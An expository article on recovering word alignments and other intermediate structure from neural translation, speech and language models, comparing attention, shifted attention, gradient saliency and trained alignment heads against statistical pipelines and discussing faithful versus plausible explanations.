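# Recovering pipeline-like intermediate structure from end-to-end models

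## From engineered stages to learned models

For decades, engineers built translation and text-analysis systems as pipelines of separate stages, each passing a readable output, such as a word alignment or parse tree, to the next. An end-to-end model is a single learned network that goes from input to output without prescribed stages. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes a sudden departure from earlier research in machine translation, as single networks displaced the statistical systems that had dominated the field. The networks came to translate better, but they left no intermediate record for a person to read, test or correct. Researchers have since tried to recover some of these intermediate results from language models, but they disagree about how well what they recover describes the way a model works.

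### A translation pipeline

*Statistical Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2008) illustrates phrase-based translation, the standard statistical method of the 2000s, with the German sentence *Morgen fliege ich nach Kanada zur Konferenz*. Word for word, this is "tomorrow fly I to Canada to-the conference". The English translation is "Tomorrow I will fly to the conference in Canada", so the system has to reorder words as well as translate them.

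Most of the work happens before the sentence arrives. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, started from European Parliament proceedings in several languages and ran a program that drew a word alignment for each pair of sentences: a set of links between each translated word and the source word it corresponds to. The program allowed each foreign word at most one English partner. They therefore ran it in both directions, kept the links that both runs produced, and added some of the links that only one run had produced. Then they collected every pair of phrases whose words link only to each other. *Nach Kanada* and "in Canada" would make such a pair. The probability of a pair comes from counting:

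φ(f | e) = count(f, e) / Σ count(f′, e)

Here f is the German phrase, e is the English phrase, and the sum runs over all German phrases f′ that occur with e. The result is a phrase table, a text file that anyone can open. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) includes a few lines of one. For the German word *Europa*, the table lists "europe" with probability 0.887 and "european" with 0.054, followed by noise such as "it" (0.004) and "we" (0.002).

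To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks each one up, and searches through possible orders. "Stage" is a slightly loose word for this part, because the search weighs lookup, order and fluency together:

p(e | f) = φ(f | e)^a × LM(e)^b × D(e, f)^c × W(e)^d

LM is a language model, which scores how fluent the English is. D penalizes reordering, W controls length, and engineers tune the four exponents. The manual for Moses, an open-source system of this kind, gives the example of translating *das ist ein kleines haus* as "this is a small house". The log score is −28.923, of which the language model contributes −27.091 and the phrase table −1.833. Moses can also print which German words each English phrase came from. It numbers words from zero, so the record for Koehn's sentence would be `Tomorrow |0-0| I |2-2| will fly |1-1| to the conference |5-6| in Canada |3-4|`.

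Such records make some errors easy to fix. With default settings, Moses translates *ein haus ist das* as "a house is the". Setting the reordering exponent to zero removes the penalty on reordering and gives "this is a house". *Open Source Statistical Machine Translation* (Koehn and Hoang, 2012) presents tools that show the training sentences in which a phrase occurred, alongside its translation in each, so an engineer can trace a bad word from the output to a table entry and then to the training data.

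The intermediate structure in engineered systems was readable, but it did not always look sensible. The phrase tables of Koehn and colleagues could include fragments like "house the". When they kept only phrases that form a unit in a parse tree, they lost more than 80% of the table and translation got worse. One reason is that this restriction excludes useful pairs such as *es gibt* and "there is", neither of which is a grammatical unit. Since the tidier structure performed worse even where engineers could choose it, there is some reason to be suspicious when structure recovered from a learned model looks like a textbook diagram.

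### An analysis pipeline

The English translation can now go through a second kind of pipeline, which analyses text. *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a widely used example. Finding what a pronoun refers to requires a little more text, so suppose the passage is "Tomorrow I will fly to the conference in Canada. It starts on Monday." A correct run would produce the following.

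| Stage | Some of its output |
|---|---|
| Split into words and sentences | two sentences, with the position of every word in the original text |
| Tag parts of speech | "fly" is a verb, "conference" a noun, "Canada" a proper noun |
| Find base forms | "starts" becomes "start" |
| Find names and dates | "Canada" is a location, "Tomorrow" and "Monday" are dates |
| Parse | "I" is the subject of "fly"; "in Canada" belongs to "conference" |
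| Resolve references | "It" is the conference |

Each stage adds its results to a shared record, usually without overwriting earlier ones, and its code declares which earlier results it needs. A user can print the whole record or any part of it.

The weakness of this design is that errors in one stage cause errors in later ones. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, observe that most such systems pass on only the single best guess of each stage. If the parser attaches "in Canada" to "fly" rather than "conference", a later stage that looks for the location of the conference will probably miss it. They cite a system for semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom, that scored 91.2 out of 100 when it received correct parses and 80.0 when it received a parser's output. This drop was easy to measure because the parse sits between two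 programs, so a researcher can replace it with a better one and run the second program again.

### The same sentence in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end translation model has no phrase table and no parser. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design on which current language models build. A transformer handles *Morgen fliege ich nach Kanada zur Konferenz* roughly as follows.

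A preliminary step splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In the English–German system, the two languages share a list of about 37,000 entries. The model turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers and adds a code for its position. The vectors then pass through the encoder, a stack of six layers. Each layer first mixes information between positions, in a step called self-attention, and then transforms the vector at each position separately. It adds the result of each step to that step's input. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

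The decoder, another stack of six layers, produces the English one token at a time. At each step it combines the tokens produced so far with the encoder's final hidden states and computes a probability for every possible next token. Many later language models use only a decoder-like stack, which processes the prompt and continues it.

If each of the seven German words is one token, the encoder layers produce 7 × 6 × 512 = 21,504 numbers for this sentence. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. Training adjusted the whole network to make correct translations probable. If the network represents alignment, word order or grammar at all, it does so in whatever way helped with that.

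Attention is the operation that moves information between positions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The model computes a query vector for the position collecting information, and a key vector and a value vector for each position it can draw from. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, and divides each score by the square root of the key length d_k. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

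Suppose the decoder has produced "Tomorrow I will fly to the conference in" and must predict the next word. To keep the arithmetic small, the example uses only three source words, keys of length four and the query (1, 1, 1, 1). All the numbers are invented.

| Source word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fliege | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 0) |
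| nach | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 1) |
| Kanada | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (4, 2) |

The softmax raises e to the power of each score, giving 1, 2.72 and 20.09, and divides each by their total, 23.80. The output is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.844 × (4, 2), or about (3.42, 1.80). Most of the output comes from *Kanada*, as we would hope if the next word is to be "Canada".

The operation is called cross-attention when the query comes from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder, as here. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has eight parallel attention units, called heads, in each of its six decoder layers, so it computes 48 separate sets of cross-attention weights for every English token.

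### Attention as learned alignment

A table of weights between English and German words looks very much like a word alignment, and its inventors described it as one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, wanted to repair a weakness of earlier encoder-decoder models, which squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. Their decoder instead computes a fresh mixture of the encoder's hidden states for every output word:

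c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here h_j is the hidden state at source position j and α_ij is its weight for output word i. A small network scores how well each source position matches the decoder's current state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. They called this network an "alignment model" and read α_ij as the probability that output word i is a translation of source word j. Li counts three uses of "attention" in their paper and more than twenty of "alignment".

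Statistical translation systems treated alignment as a hidden variable, which a separate procedure had to estimate. Bahdanau and colleagues computed a soft alignment directly, using graded weights instead of yes-or-no links, so that the training signal could pass through it and improve alignment and translation together. They also thought soft links suited language better. To translate "the man" into *l'homme*, a system has to look at "man" before it can choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*, but a hard link connects *l'* only to "the".

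The model translated better than a comparable network without attention, scoring 26.75 against 17.82 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The evidence that its weights were alignments was much weaker. The three researchers inspected plots for four sentences by eye and found that they agreed with intuition. Li points out that in one plot, "said" is tied almost as strongly to a full stop as to *dit*. Stahlberg shows a similar plot for English and German, which links "is" to *ist* although nobody had trained the system to align words.

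The model's design also makes the weights harder to interpret. The weight α_ij belongs to a hidden state, and Bahdanau and colleagues built their encoder so that each hidden state carries information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words. A large weight on the position of *Kanada* is therefore not quite the same as a large weight on the word itself.

### Three claims about recovered structure

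The German verb *fliege* is in the present tense, but the translation has "will fly". A grammarian would explain this by saying that *Morgen*, "tomorrow", modifies the verb. Someone who finds this link inside a learned model and offers it as the explanation makes three claims that each need different evidence.

One claim is that a person can read the structure from the model. This is true if, for example, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) reliably recovers the link between *Morgen* and *fliege*. A stronger claim is that the model uses the structure. Testing this requires an intervention that changes the part of the hidden states carrying the link, to see whether the tense of the translation changes too. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) insist on distinguishing the two claims, because a translation model may encode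 a sentence's syntax tree and still translate by superficial cues.

The remaining claim is that the structure explains a particular output. A model could rely on such links in general and still have written "will" in this sentence for another reason, perhaps because *Morgen* at the start of a sentence so often appeared with "will" in its training data, whatever verb came next. An audit of a single decision usually needs evidence for this claim, but the available evidence often shows only that the structure can be read from the model.

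The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations applies to all of the above. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a complete copy of a model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. Their opposite example is to ask users which words they would have relied on and present the answers as the model's reasons, which would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

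Jacovi and Goldberg warn against explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For a related reason, they reject testing explanations against human-made correct answers, because this rewards a method for showing what the model should have done rather than what it did.

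That last rule applies to much of the research into recovered structure, which compares extracted alignments with human-drawn links (as the alignment error rate does) or extracted trees with human-made parses. Such scores are evidence that a person can read the structure from the model, but they are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

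### What this means for an audit

In a pipeline, each stage receives only the recorded output of earlier stages. If the record attaches "in Canada" to "fly", the role labeller used that attachment, right or wrong, and an auditor can correct it and rerun the later stages. The record is faithful by construction, even when it contains an odd unit such as "house the", but only about what passed from one stage to the next. It does not contain the reasons for the tagger's and parser's outputs, and both are usually statistical models themselves.

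A learned model's decision does not necessarily depend on the structure an observer recovers from it. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so information can bypass any single layer. The same information may also sit in several attention heads, or in parts of the hidden state that a probe doesn't read. An auditor might find one head that links "Canada" to *Kanada* in every sentence, switch it off, and still get the same translation.

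## Extracting word alignments from attention

Bahdanau and colleagues judged the alignments in their translation model by looking at four plots. Later researchers turned attention weights into explicit links between words and scored them against links drawn by people. The first results for transformers were poor, but they improved a great deal once researchers learned which layer and attention heads to use and when to read the weights. Trained translation models do contain good word alignments, which can be extracted when these choices are suitable.

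An end-to-end model can translate without extracted word alignments, but they still have uses. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) mentions several: putting hyperlinks on the right words in translated web pages, enforcing a company's terminology, and spotting source words that the model skipped.

### From weights to links

Researchers usually give the model a sentence, feed it a human translation word by word, and record the cross-attention weights at each step. They don't let the model translate freely because human-drawn alignment links exist only for particular translations. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) point out in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that using a fixed translation may force the model to process words to which it assigns low probability, which could make the extracted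 links noisier.

The next step is to average the weights of all the heads in one decoder layer. This gives a table with a row for each word of the translation and a column for each source word. For *Ich fliege nach Kanada* and its translation "I will fly to Canada", the table might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | ich | fliege | nach | Kanada | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | ich |
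| will | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | fliege |
| fly | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 | fliege |
| to | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Kanada |
| Canada | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.80 | Kanada |

Each English word then gets a link to the German word with the highest weight in its row. The example contains one wrong link, because "to" should be linked with *nach*. When the model splits words into pieces, researchers usually count two words as linked if any of their pieces are.

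*Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (Zouhar and Pylypenko, 2021) describes this as turning a soft alignment into a hard one. Taking the highest weight gives every English word exactly one link, even words like "will" that have no clear German counterpart. The main alternative is to keep every pair whose weight is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the correct links but also lets in more wrong ones.

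Finally, researchers repeat the procedure with a model that translates from English to German and merge the two sets of links. Keeping only the links found in both directions raises precision, the share of extracted links that are correct. Keeping links found in either direction raises recall, the share of human-annotated links that the procedure finds. Most of the studies below use grow-diagonal, a compromise between the two like the one Koehn and colleagues used for their phrase tables.

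### Alignment error rate

People don't always agree about links such as the one between "will" and *fliege*. Standard test sets therefore let annotators mark a link as sure or merely possible, and every sure link also counts as possible. The alignment error rate (AER) uses both kinds:

AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of extracted links, S the sure human links and P the possible ones. The vertical bars stand for the number of links in a set. An AER of 0 is perfect, and 1 means no extracted link matches a human one. Most papers multiply AER by 100.

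Suppose the annotators marked four sure links (I–*ich*, fly–*fliege*, to–*nach*, Canada–*Kanada*) and added will–*fliege* as possible. The table above yields five links. Three are sure and four are either sure or possible, so the AER is 1 − (3 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 0.22. An extractor that found exactly the four sure links would score 0, as would one that also found the possible link.

Now suppose the English-to-German model links all four German words correctly. Both directions agree on three links, all of them sure links, and their AER is 1 − (3 + 3) / (3 + 4), or 0.14. Keeping only these links removes the mistake but leaves "will" and "to" unlinked.

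One weakness of AER is that it counts every word equally. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) presents an aligner that had an AER of 17.7 on English and German, and 11.8 when stopwords (words with little meaning of their own) were left out. A rival aligner had a better AER on all words (16.4) but did worse at the practical task of carrying labels over from an English translation to the original German text. Small differences in AER should probably not count for much.

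### Early comparisons

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with fast-align, a popular statistical aligner. For each output word, they checked whether the source word that fast-align picked also had the highest attention weight. They tested six translation systems from the University of Edinburgh, all recurrent networks of the kind Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced.

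Koehn and Knowles found that attention and fast-align matched 72.5–78.0% of the time in five translation directions, but only 14.9% of the time in the sixth, German to English. In the plotted example, every link seemed to be off by one position. The system still translated well. The researchers knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch, and had seen an equally large one under other data conditions.

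Fast-align makes mistakes too, so a match rate of 75% may understate how good the attention links were, but those mistakes can't explain the 14.9% rate for German to English. Someone who had checked only English to German, where the rate was 77.2%, would have had good reason to trust attention as an alignment. If they had then relied on the German-to-English weights, they would have picked the wrong word most of the time, and they couldn't have detected the problem from the translations.

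Koehn and Knowles also explain why attention might differ from alignment in general. To translate a verb, a model may need to attend to the verb's subject and object to determine its meaning. This would spread the attention weights over several words, but it probably wouldn't shift them all by one position.

With transformers, the problem looked worse. Ding and colleagues read attention from the final decoder layer of a German–English transformer and got an AER of 42.3 after merging directions, compared with 36.9 for a recurrent network. GIZA++, the standard statistical aligner, scored 21.4 on the same sentences. It needs only pairs of translated sentences, without human-drawn links. In essence, it estimates how likely each word in one language is to translate each word in the other, uses these estimates to work out the probable links, and then uses the links to improve the estimates. GIZA++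 stayed competitive with neural aligners until the late 2010s, which Li describes as "surprising longevity".

Garg and colleagues found that alignment quality depended heavily on the choice of layer. In their German–English transformer, which had six decoder layers, the bottom three gave alignment error rates (AERs) of 90 or more, which is nearly useless. The fifth layer gave 32.6 and the sixth gave 56.3. Averaging over all the layers, a common approach at the time, gave 55.8.

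### Reading the links one step later

Alignments extracted from attention can be wrong partly because, at each step, the decoder reads the previous word and computes its attention weights before it chooses the next one. Suppose it has translated *Morgen fliege ich nach Kanada zur Konferenz* as far as "Tomorrow I will fly to". The next word could be "Canada", or it could be "the", as in "the conference". The correct link is *Kanada* in the first case and *zur* in the second. But the weights at this step are the same whichever word comes next, so the extracted link must be wrong for at least one of them. Ding and colleagues raised this objection and took it as a reason to look beyond attention.

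Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, kept the attention weights and read them one step later. Let W(i, j) be the averaged weight on source word j at decoding step i, the step that produces target word i. The two methods score a link between target word i and source word j as follows:

naive: S(i, j) = W(i, j)

shifted: S(i, j) = W(i + 1, j)

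At step i + 1, the decoder takes target word i as input, so the attention weights can depend on that word. To align "Canada", the shifted method uses the row of weights computed after "Canada" was added to the translation. This requires no retraining or changes to the model. However, because the model computes these weights after choosing the word, even an accurate link may not explain the choice.

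To check the idea behind the shift, Chen and colleagues tested which word a decoder hidden state represents. They trained small networks to map each hidden state to a word vector and looked for the nearest word in the same sentence. At every layer, this identified the word the decoder had just read in more than 98% of cases. It identified the word the decoder was about to write in 83.5% of cases at the best layer, and much less often near the bottom. In the lower layers, the naive method therefore takes weights that belong mainly to the word just read and assigns them to the next word.

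The shift made a large difference. These are the results for German and English with both directions merged.

| Method | AER |
|---|---|
| Naive, fifth layer | 28.1 |
| Naive, average of all layers | 39.8 |
| Shifted, third layer | 17.9 |
| Shifted, average of all layers | 45.5 |
| Fast-align | 25.7 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 |
| Added alignment module | 15.4 |

The shifted links were as good as those of GIZA++, even though nobody had trained the translation model to align words. Results were similar for other languages. The shift cut AER from 16.0 to 6.6 for French and English, and from 30.9 to 23.9 for Romanian and English, where GIZA++ scored 26.0. For Chinese and English, a much more distant pair, the shift cut AER from 28.9 to 20.2, slightly worse than the 18.5 of GIZA++. Figures for GIZA++ vary a little between papers, partly because researchers split words into pieces differently.

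The last row of the table comes from an extra attention unit that Chen and colleagues attached to the third layer and trained on the merged shifted links, while keeping the translation model fixed. The unit added 1.4% to the number of parameters and gave the best alignments, but it doesn't change how the model translates. The 15.4 therefore measures how well a trained unit can extract alignments from the hidden states, much like a probe, while the 17.9 comes from weights that the model computes as it translates.

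Chen and colleagues also tested the links on a practical task, translation with a dictionary. They gave the model up to three dictionary entries per sentence and replaced an output word with the dictionary's translation whenever the links tied it to the entry's source word. To imitate an ideal dictionary, they took the entries from the reference translations. For German to English, the BLEU score was 32.3 without a dictionary, 33.7 with naive links, 34.3 with shifted links and 34.8 with the added module. Naive links gave more than half of the total gain, and shifted links added only 0.6 BLEU despite an AER ten points lower, so how accurate an alignment needs to be depends a lot on the task.

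The same timing problem may partly explain the German-to-English offset in Koehn and Knowles, but all six of their systems computed attention before choosing the word, and only one showed the offset.

### Choosing a layer without human labels

The shift also changes which layer to extract alignments from. The next table compares the naive results of Garg and colleagues with the shifted results of Chen and colleagues, both for German to English.

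| Decoder layer | Naive AER (Garg and colleagues) | Shifted AER (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 90.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 80.5 |
| 6 (top) | 56.3 | 81.5 |

The two groups trained different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower layers clearly attend to the source of the word just read, and the upper layers to the source of the next word. Layer 3 has the worst score in one column and the best in the other. Averaging all the layers mixes weights for two different words, which is presumably why the shifted method scored 45.5 when no layer was chosen.

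The layers that align each word also change during training. Chen and colleagues compared saved versions of one model and found that layers 3 and 4 at first aligned the word just read. As translation improved, layer 4 switched to aligning the next word, layers 1 and 2 began to align the word just read, and layer 6 became worse at aligning the next word. They suggest that layer 5 was already aligning the next word, which freed layer 6 to collect other information. Garg and colleagues saw something similar in a larger English-to-German model, whose naive AER was lowest, at 42.7, after five passes through the training data and had risen to 66.5 by the end of training. A layer that gives good alignments may therefore stop doing so as training continues.

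How, then, can anyone choose a layer? Garg and colleagues compared AERs on the human-labelled test set, as Chen and colleagues point out. That option isn't available for most language pairs, because nobody has labelled any sentences. Chen and colleagues instead used the agreement between two models, one for each direction:

1. Extract links from each of the six layers of the German-to-English model, and likewise from the English-to-German model.
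2. For each of the 36 combinations of layers, calculate an AER that treats one model's links as the extracted set and the other's as the reference.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest value.

The reasoning is that two separately trained models are unlikely to agree on many links unless the links in both reflect which words translate each other. The lowest value was 34.2, for layer 3 in both models. Every combination that included layer 5 or 6 was above 84. Layer 3 also had the lowest true AER when checked against the human links, at 20.9 and 25.7 in the two directions, which confirmed the choice. It was also the best layer for the other language pairs tested.

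This check would probably have caught the offset that Koehn and Knowles found, since the German-to-English links would not have matched those from English to German. It can't detect mistakes that both models make.

### Gradients instead of attention

Ding and colleagues took a different route around the timing problem. Rather than read attention weights, they asked how the probability of a chosen word would respond to a small change in each source word. If w_i is the vector that represents source word i at the model's input, the word's saliency for target word t is

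ψ(i, t) = ∂p(t)/∂w_i · w_i

The first factor measures how sensitive p(t), the probability of the target word, is to each number in the vector. The dot product multiplies each sensitivity by the corresponding number and adds up the results. Because the calculation starts from a particular target word, "the" and "Canada" can receive different links at the same step.

The sign of the saliency also matters. In one of their German sentences, an earlier version of the method, which used only the size of the gradient, strongly connected *nur* ("only") with "should", although the human translation had left *nur* out. With the formula above, the saliency of *nur* for "should" was strongly negative, meaning that *nur* made "should" less likely and so was clearly not its source.

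On a transformer, plain gradients gave a merged German–English AER of 77.4, far worse than attention's 42.3. Ding and colleagues blame the model's strong non-linearity, because the gradient describes only tiny changes around the exact input, and slightly larger changes may have quite different effects. They therefore used SmoothGrad, a technique from image recognition, to average the saliency over 30 runs, each with random noise added to the word vectors. This lowered the AER to 29.0. The same smoothing made attention worse (48.6), so the noise alone didn't cause the improvement.

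Later results undercut Ding and colleagues' conclusion that attention weights alone are not enough for clean alignments. Their attention baseline came from the final layer, which is a poor source of alignments. Chen and colleagues used the same model configuration and got 28.1 from the fifth layer, about the same as smoothed gradients, and 17.9 after shifting the reading by a step. Most of the apparent advantage of gradients over attention seems to have come from the choice of layer.

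Gradients avoid that choice but require choosing how much noise to add. With too little, the links stay close to the bad ones from plain gradients, and with too much they become almost random. Ding and colleagues set the level using 30 sentences from the test set. The method also needs 30 forward and backward passes through the model for each sentence pair, while attention needs a single forward pass.

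They give three possible sources for the remaining errors: the model may not have learned the alignment, the method may have failed to recover it, or the human links may be ambiguous. They could not tell which were responsible. The shifted results suggest that the method caused a good part of the errors, since a very similar model turned out to contain much better links.

Zouhar and Pylypenko tried several related methods, such as deleting a source word and measuring how far the probability of each target word falls. Their best single method, a cruder one, gave a translation model one source word and one target word at a time, as if they were a complete sentence pair, and used the resulting probability as the score. Its AER for Czech and English was 0.31, better than fast-align's 0.38 on the same data. This method uses the model as a dictionary and ignores the sentence, so a moderately good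 AER is weak evidence that a method captures how the model handled a particular sentence.

Ebing and colleagues' aligner also works without translating. It runs the two sentences separately through the encoder of a multilingual translation model, compares the hidden states of every pair of words, and keeps the pairs that score above a threshold in both directions. Its AER of 17.7 for English and German is close to that of the shifted method, even though the aligner does not use the decoder.

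### Training a head to align

Engineers who need good links can also train the model to provide them. Garg and colleagues picked one head in the fifth layer, more or less at random, and trained the model on two goals at once:

L = L_t + λ L_a

L_t is the usual translation loss. L_a is high when the chosen head puts little weight on the source words it should attend to according to a set of alignment labels. The factor λ sets the balance between the two losses, and 0.05 worked best.

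The labels came from an earlier run of the same kind of model, with the naive method applied to layer 5. Training on them lowered the German–English AER from 32.6 to 25.4. Merging the two directions explains much of why a model can improve by learning from its own mediocre alignments. In a larger experiment, the merged naive links had a recall of only 29.6%, but 94.2% of them were correct, so the head learned from few examples that were nearly all correct.

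Garg and colleagues dealt with the timing problem by running the decoder twice. The first run uses only the earlier words and trains the model to translate. The second uses the whole translation, including the word to be aligned, and trains the alignment head. This reduced the AER to 20.2. Using GIZA++ links as labels instead brought it to 16.0, better than GIZA++'s own 18.9 on the same word pieces. In some cases the trained head used context sensibly. For example, it linked "them" to *Voraussetzungen* ("criteria"), which was what the speaker meant, while GIZA++ did not.

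Training with GIZA++ links left translation quality unchanged in the larger experiment, where German-to-English BLEU was 33.1 with and without it. That is good for an engineer, but an auditor might doubt that the model uses the alignments to translate. Garg and colleagues trained only one head so that the model could either use its result or rely more on the other heads, and we would expect unchanged translations if the model mostly ignored that head. A head trained this way is closer to an additional output than to structure recovered from how the model translates.

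### Word timings in a speech recogniser

Speech is a clearer test of word alignment than translation. Finding when each word occurs in a recording is less ambiguous than matching words across languages, and the words come in the same order in the sound and the text. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) studied OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, which has an encoder for the sound and a decoder for the text. The medium-sized version has 24 decoder layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 cross-attention maps for each recording. Each map has a row for every text token and a column for every 20 milliseconds of sound.

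Yeh and colleagues first asked whether any of the heads contained accurate timings. For each recording in TIMIT, a collection of speech with phonetic transcriptions, they used the correct timings to find the head with the best score, which they call the oracle head. Its score shows roughly how accurate a single head's timings can be, but choosing heads this way isn't a usable method because it requires the correct timings in advance.

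To choose heads without the answers, they scored each map by how concentrated its weights were:

s(A) = Σ_k ‖A_k‖ + Σ_t ‖A_t‖

A_k is the row for token k, A_t is the column for time slice t, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A row of weights (1, 0, 0, 0) has length 1, while (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has length 0.5, so maps with sharp peaks score higher. The column term raises the score of maps in which each time slice belongs to only one token. Yeh and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring maps for each recording and averaged them.

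They also split the transcript into single-letter tokens, because Whisper normally writes a common word such as "dark" as one token, and its attention then spreads over a fairly wide stretch of sound. They first transcribed the recording with Whisper, then fed the spelled-out transcript back through the decoder and saved the attention maps. Whisper had not been trained on text spelled like this, but the maps were sharper.

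The last step, dynamic time warping, turns the averaged map Ā into start and end times. It looks for the best path from the first token and first slice of sound to the last token and last slice. The path may move to the next token, the next slice or both, but never backwards. The cost Q of reaching token i at slice t is

Q(i, t) = min(Q(i−1, t), Q(i, t−1), Q(i−1, t−1)) − Ā(i, t) / ‖Ā_t‖

Higher attention means a lower penalty, so the path with the lowest total penalty follows the high weights across the attention map. A word ends where the path leaves its last letter.

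Yeh and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall. They counted a predicted word as correct if it was the right word and its predicted end was within 50 milliseconds of the true end.

| Heads | Tokens | TIMIT F1 at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set supplied with Whisper | word pieces | 41.2 |
| Average of the upper half of the layers | word pieces | 64.0 |
| Ten most concentrated heads | characters | 80.7 |
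| Oracle head | word pieces | 76.0 |
| Oracle head | characters | 90.4 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | phones | 91.0 |

Whisper's best heads came within a point of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program built for this task, although nobody had trained Whisper to produce timings this way. The oracle score slightly overstates how well the heads do, because the best of 384 heads is chosen separately for each recording using the correct alignments, and that head will sometimes be best by luck.

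The tokens, the selection of heads and the number of heads all mattered. Using characters as tokens raised the oracle score from 76.0 to 90.4, but averaging all 384 heads without selection gave only 42.4, even with characters. The top 20 heads gave 75.0, and the single most concentrated head gave just 35.2. That head was not the oracle head for any TIMIT recording. The sharpest map, which a person would most naturally pick as an alignment, was therefore a bad choice, and the method worked because it averaged several good candidates.

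No small, fixed set of heads worked in every case. The set supplied with Whisper did worse than averaging the upper layers, and choosing heads separately for each recording did best. These results suggest that one cannot identify a single "alignment head" once and then rely on it.

Yeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Canary-1B, a speech model from another family. Selecting heads scored 35.4, and the oracle head scored 63.8. Canary-1B divides sound into 80-millisecond slices, which are too coarse for a test that allows an error of only 50 milliseconds. When they allowed an error of 100 milliseconds, the oracle head's score rose to 84.1. A gradient method they tried on Whisper scored 63.2, about the same as averaging the upper layers.

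### Language models without cross-attention

In a decoder-only language model, the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far are all in one sequence, and self-attention connects them. The model has no separate set of attention weights from translation to source, so the links between translated and source words are harder to isolate.

Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, recovered alignments from Gemma-4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google. In their diagnostic examples, only about 17% of the attention from the words being drafted went to the source text, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt, including the instruction and the translation so far. They used GPT-5-mini to link words in a set of sentence pairs, then scored each of Gemma's 336 attention heads by how often its highest weight on the source fell on the linked word. For English to German, the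 best eight heads together found the right source token 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all 336. The results for Chinese and Italian were similar.

Fuxa and Macháček used these links in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The model drafts a few words ahead, and the system checks which source word each drafted word points to. It accepts the draft until it reaches a word whose source lies beyond the speech it treats as safe to translate, then waits for more speech. The recovered links control when the system waits, but they don't have to be very accurate. When Fuxa and Macháček used all the heads instead of the best eight, translation quality was nearly the same and the delay grew by about a tenth of a second. They also note that switching to a different model requires selecting the heads again.

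The method builds on *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which found a small group of alignment heads in every language model it examined, with much the same heads active across language pairs. Removing these heads made translation sharply worse, while removing random other heads had little effect. This result goes further than the extraction studies above because it is evidence that the models use the heads, not just that a person can read links from them.

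However, a head can matter for translation without aligning words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes crucial heads that attend mainly to source words from others that attend mainly to cues in the prompt, such as the name of a language or a colon. Extracting alignments from all the crucial heads would mix the two kinds.

When one language model is used to find the alignment heads of another, the result may depend on which model does the labelling. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and a version of Qwen3 as labellers for a related kind of head. Both gave the same top 15 heads for English, and 13 of the 15 matched for Chinese. The selection therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of labeller, though the two models could share some errors.

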